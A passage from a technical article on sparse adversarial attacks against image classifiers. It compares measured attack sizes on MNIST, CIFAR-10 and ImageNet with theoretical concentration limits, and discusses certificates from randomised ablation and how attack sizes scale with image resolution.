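| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | pixels | at most 13% | at least 53 | at least 18 | over 20 | – |
| ImageNet, standard training | channel values | 24–35% | 513–568 | 76–140 | 5 | – |
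| ImageNet, XCiT, trained against L∞ attacks | channel values | 28% | 546 | 115 | 23 | – |
| The same XCiT network | pixels | 28% | 315 | 66 | at most 20 | – |
| ImageNet, randomised ablation | pixels | – | – | – | – | 16 |

DDN and TRADES are forms of adversarial training, and XCiT is a type of image transformer. L1 attacks limit the summed size of all changes. Some of the error rates are upper estimates, based on the share of images counted as fooled within a small attack budget. The attacks almost never succeeded with few changes, so nearly all of those images must have been misclassified from the start.

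The ImageNet error rates are the least certain. Cinà and colleagues list accuracies of 56% and 64% for two other networks but report a median of zero changes for both, which would mean that each misclassified at least half of the unaltered images. This uncertainty has little effect on the general limit, which falls only from 568 to 513 channel values as the error rate rises from 24% to 35%.

### How much the results depend on the attack

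The medians found by attacks are upper estimates, because a better search might find smaller changes. On the MNIST network with TRADES training, the eight attacks in the comparison gave medians between 9 and 463 pixels. Results also varied by method in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025), where three attacks on one small convolutional network changed averages of 11, 17 and 29 pixels on the same 100 MNIST images.

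An earlier attack, the one-pixel attack that Su and colleagues published in 2019, substantially lowered the accuracy of many leading image classifiers by changing a single pixel. SparseFool, also from 2019, approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface. It produced the median of 463 pixels in the comparison above.

More recent work measures how many images a network still classifies correctly when an attack may change a fixed number of whole pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or Euclidean attacks. With 20 pixels, σ-zero left between 19% and 37% of the images correctly classified, while the newer attack left between 3% and 12%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of channel values changed instead of the number of pixels, but it suggests that some of the medians in the table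 are still too high.

The same work tested two networks trained against sparse attacks that could change up to 120 pixels. This exceeds the 97 pixels at which the theorem guarantees 99% risk for a 32 × 32 image at a 1% error rate. The training made the networks more robust, but only to attacks on far fewer than 120 pixels. The first network, sAT, still classified 57% of the images correctly after attacks on 10 pixels, 46% after 15 and about 20% after 30. The second, sTRADES, classified 58% correctly after attacks on 20 pixels, and a longer search for attacks reduced this to 55%.

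Results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32 × 32 images, are similar. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compared six networks trained against attacks that change up to 60 pixels. The networks classified between 42% and 55% of the images correctly against the strongest combination of attacks on 10 pixels. The best of them was right on 64% of unaltered images, so its limit for half of all images is about 42 pixels.

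### Certificates from random subsets of pixels

A certificate gives a lower limit on the number of pixels that any attack, including future ones, must change. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtained one by hiding most of the image. Their method chooses k of the image's d pixels at random, marks the others as missing and uses a network to label the result. It repeats this many times with different subsets and outputs the most common label.

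The network must distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so for greyscale images Levine and Feizi store a pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). They train the network on images with the same number of missing pixels.

Suppose an adversary changes ρ pixels. A random subset avoids all of them with probability C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The network then sees exactly what it would have seen in the original image, so its vote is the same. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most

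Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

If the network gives the correct label to more than ½ + Δ of all subsets, that label keeps a majority however the adversary chooses the pixels and their new colours. The method estimates this share from a random sample of subsets, so the certificate holds with a stated high probability.

On MNIST, where d = 784, Levine and Feizi reached about 97% accuracy with k = 45. With ρ = 8, Δ is 0.38, so a certificate against eight changes requires 88% of the votes, which at least half of the test images received. The median certificate on ImageNet was 16 pixels. A method developed at the same time, which adds random noise instead of hiding pixels, had median certificates of 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

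The formula also limits how many changed pixels the method can certify. Even a unanimous vote gives no certificate once Δ reaches one half, which happens at 12 changed pixels for k = 45. The largest possible certificate is about 0.69·d/k pixels, so certifying more changes means showing the network less of the image. Certifying 65 changes on MNIST would require showing it at most seven pixels, and with five the accuracy was only about 32%.

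Other methods aim for stronger guarantees from votes on parts of an image. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) guaranteed that the correct label stays among the three most likely for 69.2% of ImageNet images when an adversary changes five pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the pixels into separate groups instead of drawing random subsets. It reports larger guarantees than randomised ablation and covers adversaries who tamper with the training data as well.

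For the MNIST classifier with 45 visible pixels, the certificate guarantees that at least half of the digits can withstand any 8 pixel changes. The attacks available in 2019 needed a median of 31 changes, so the true median minimum is somewhere between 8 and 31.

### Why attacks need so few changes

The theorem gives an upper limit for every classifier with a given error rate, including the one whose errors are hardest to reach, so smaller observed numbers are consistent with it. Part of the gap may also arise because the proof covers every product distribution. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the limit is 106 channel values for any product distribution but only 45 for fair coins, and attacks need to change 5. If fair coins are the worst case, as Talagrand expected, the limit of 45 holds for every product distribution, but it is still nine times the number attacks need.

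Training accounts for much of the rest. All the CIFAR-10 networks classify the same images, and the L1-trained network has a lower limit than the standard one (92 instead of 106) because it makes more errors. But its measured median is higher, at 32 compared with 5 for the standard network. Neither the number of coordinates nor the error rate can explain why it is higher. The difference fits the third view, in which a few changes are enough when a network gives some pixels a large influence, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with unequal weights.

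A classifier can recognise most digits without depending on any particular few pixels. Randomised ablation classifies random subsets of 45 of an image's 784 pixels, which are enough to recognise most digits, and takes a vote over the results. Each pixel appears in only about 6% of the subsets, so changing one pixel can affect only that share of the votes.

Shamir and colleagues argue that about m changes should be enough to fool a classifier with m classes, an argument that led to the 11-pixel experiment on MNIST. For the standard networks in the table, the median number of channel values changed is 5 on both CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Both medians are consistent with this rough upper limit, but the argument does not explain why they are equal.

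Attacks also have an easier task than the one in the error-region theorem, because they can set pixels to any value from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees nearby errors that could occur naturally, because its proof still works if one removes from the error region every input that the distribution never produces. Suppose that every pixel value in a class lies between 0 and 0.1, and that a network changes its label when the sum of the values rises by 9. Changing the label takes at least 90 pixel changes within the natural range, but turning 10 pixels white is enough. Cinà and colleagues note that sparse perturbations are usually easy to see, as one would expect if attacks rely on unusual pixel values.

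Another difference is that an attack counts as successful even if the new label is correct for the altered image. This probably matters little for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a few changed values rarely alter what a picture shows. It could matter more for MNIST, where people relabelled many digits after a median of 25 pixel changes.

The high error rates of ImageNet networks do not explain the gap either. At an error rate of 20%, the limit for half of all 224 × 224 images is about 340 pixels, and the limit for fair coins is 94. The limit for fair coins would fall to 20 pixels only at an error rate of 43%. XCiT has an error rate of about 28%, but changing 20 pixels is enough to make it wrong on more than half of the images.

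### A result that would contradict the assumptions

Measurements below the limit cannot show that images are concentrated, because a badly trained classifier would produce them on any distribution. If MNIST images were as concentrated as a product distribution, no classifier with a 1% error rate could keep more than half of the digits safe from 65 pixel changes, or more than 1% safe from 85. A classifier that exceeded either limit would show that MNIST images are less concentrated than a product distribution.

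No classifier in the table comes close to this. Randomised ablation reaches 31 of the 57 pixels that its error rate allows, and only against attacks from 2019. On CIFAR-10, the L1-trained network reaches 32 of 92 channel values. Both numbers are slightly above the corresponding limits for fair coins, which are 26 and 31. But failed attacks do not prove that an image is safe, and the certificate for the ablation classifier covers only 8 pixels.

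MNIST is also a poor dataset for this test, because changing 65 pixels is more than enough to turn a 1 into a 7. A network that still output 1 after that change would pass an ordinary robustness test but be wrong under the error-region definition, so it could appear to exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem.

A valid test must show that the classifier correctly labels what the altered images now show. Large photographs would be more suitable, since 340 pixels are only 0.7% of a 224 × 224 image, about the area of an 18 × 18 patch. Someone would still have to check whether such a patch changes the true label. The certified median of 16 pixels is far below what the test requires.

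The test can succeed on artificial data, such as the enlarged digits described earlier. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a 16 × 16 block, the limit for half of the images at a 1% error rate is 1,031 pixels. Box-NN with block medians would give at least half of the test digits a certificate of 1,791 pixels, which exceeds the limit at any error rate above one in a million.

Changes in the true label cannot explain this result, because two genuine enlarged digits that differ in at most 1,031 pixels differ in at most four blocks, which is hardly ever enough to turn one digit into another. The enlarged digits exceed the limit because their pixels repeat one another, so they are far from independent. Pixels in real photographs are less dependent than these, but still not independent.

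The same test is much less informative about the bounded-density theorem. If a classifier kept half of an MNIST class safe from 65 pixel changes, and assigned that class's label to at most half of the cube, the density bound U would have to be at least about 55, and nobody disputes that image classes are at least that dense.

### Whether the numbers grow with resolution

The median number of changes is 5 for both the standard CIFAR-10 network and the standard ImageNet network, although a 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many channel values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the number of changes grew like √n, the ImageNet median would be 35, and if it grew like n, it would be 245.

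This comparison understates the growth, because the ImageNet network misclassifies many more unaltered images, and each of these counts as needing zero changes. But even among the images it classifies correctly, at least half are misclassified after 24 or fewer pixel changes, so their median is still below 35.

For the more resistant images, the number of pixels an attack must change grows more clearly with image size. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that a standard network still classifies about 21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after attacks on 3 pixels. For a standard ImageNet network, the share is similar, 17%, after attacks on 20 pixels. The increase from 3 to 20 pixels is close to the factor of seven that √n growth would give.

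XCiT networks can be compared across the two datasets with the architecture held fixed. On CIFAR-10, about 9% of images are still classified correctly when 20 pixels are changed. On ImageNet, the share is 26% at 50 pixels and 14.5% at 100. If it keeps falling by the same proportion with every 50 extra pixels, it will reach 9% at about 140 pixels. Scaling the 20 pixels from CIFAR-10 in proportion to √n also gives 140, while scaling them in proportion to n gives 980.

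These results range from no growth at the median to roughly √n growth among the most resistant images, and none suggests growth in proportion to n. They are weak evidence about the effect of resolution, because ImageNet also has different pictures and 100 times as many classes, and a sparse attack has many more pixels to search. Even √n growth would not show that concentration is the cause, because the number of pixels needed to fool majority votes and wide random networks also grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors.

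The certified medians grow slowly too, from 8 pixels on MNIST to 16 on ImageNet, although ImageNet images have 64 times as many pixels. The formula for randomised ablation allows much faster growth. If a network needed the same number k of visible pixels at every resolution, the largest possible certificate would grow in proportion to the total number of pixels. This would be roughly true for enlarged digits, because 45 random pixels reveal about as much of an enlarged digit as of the original. A better-controlled experiment would train the same architecture on the same photographs at several sizes and attack each version with sparse changes, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did for Euclidean distance.
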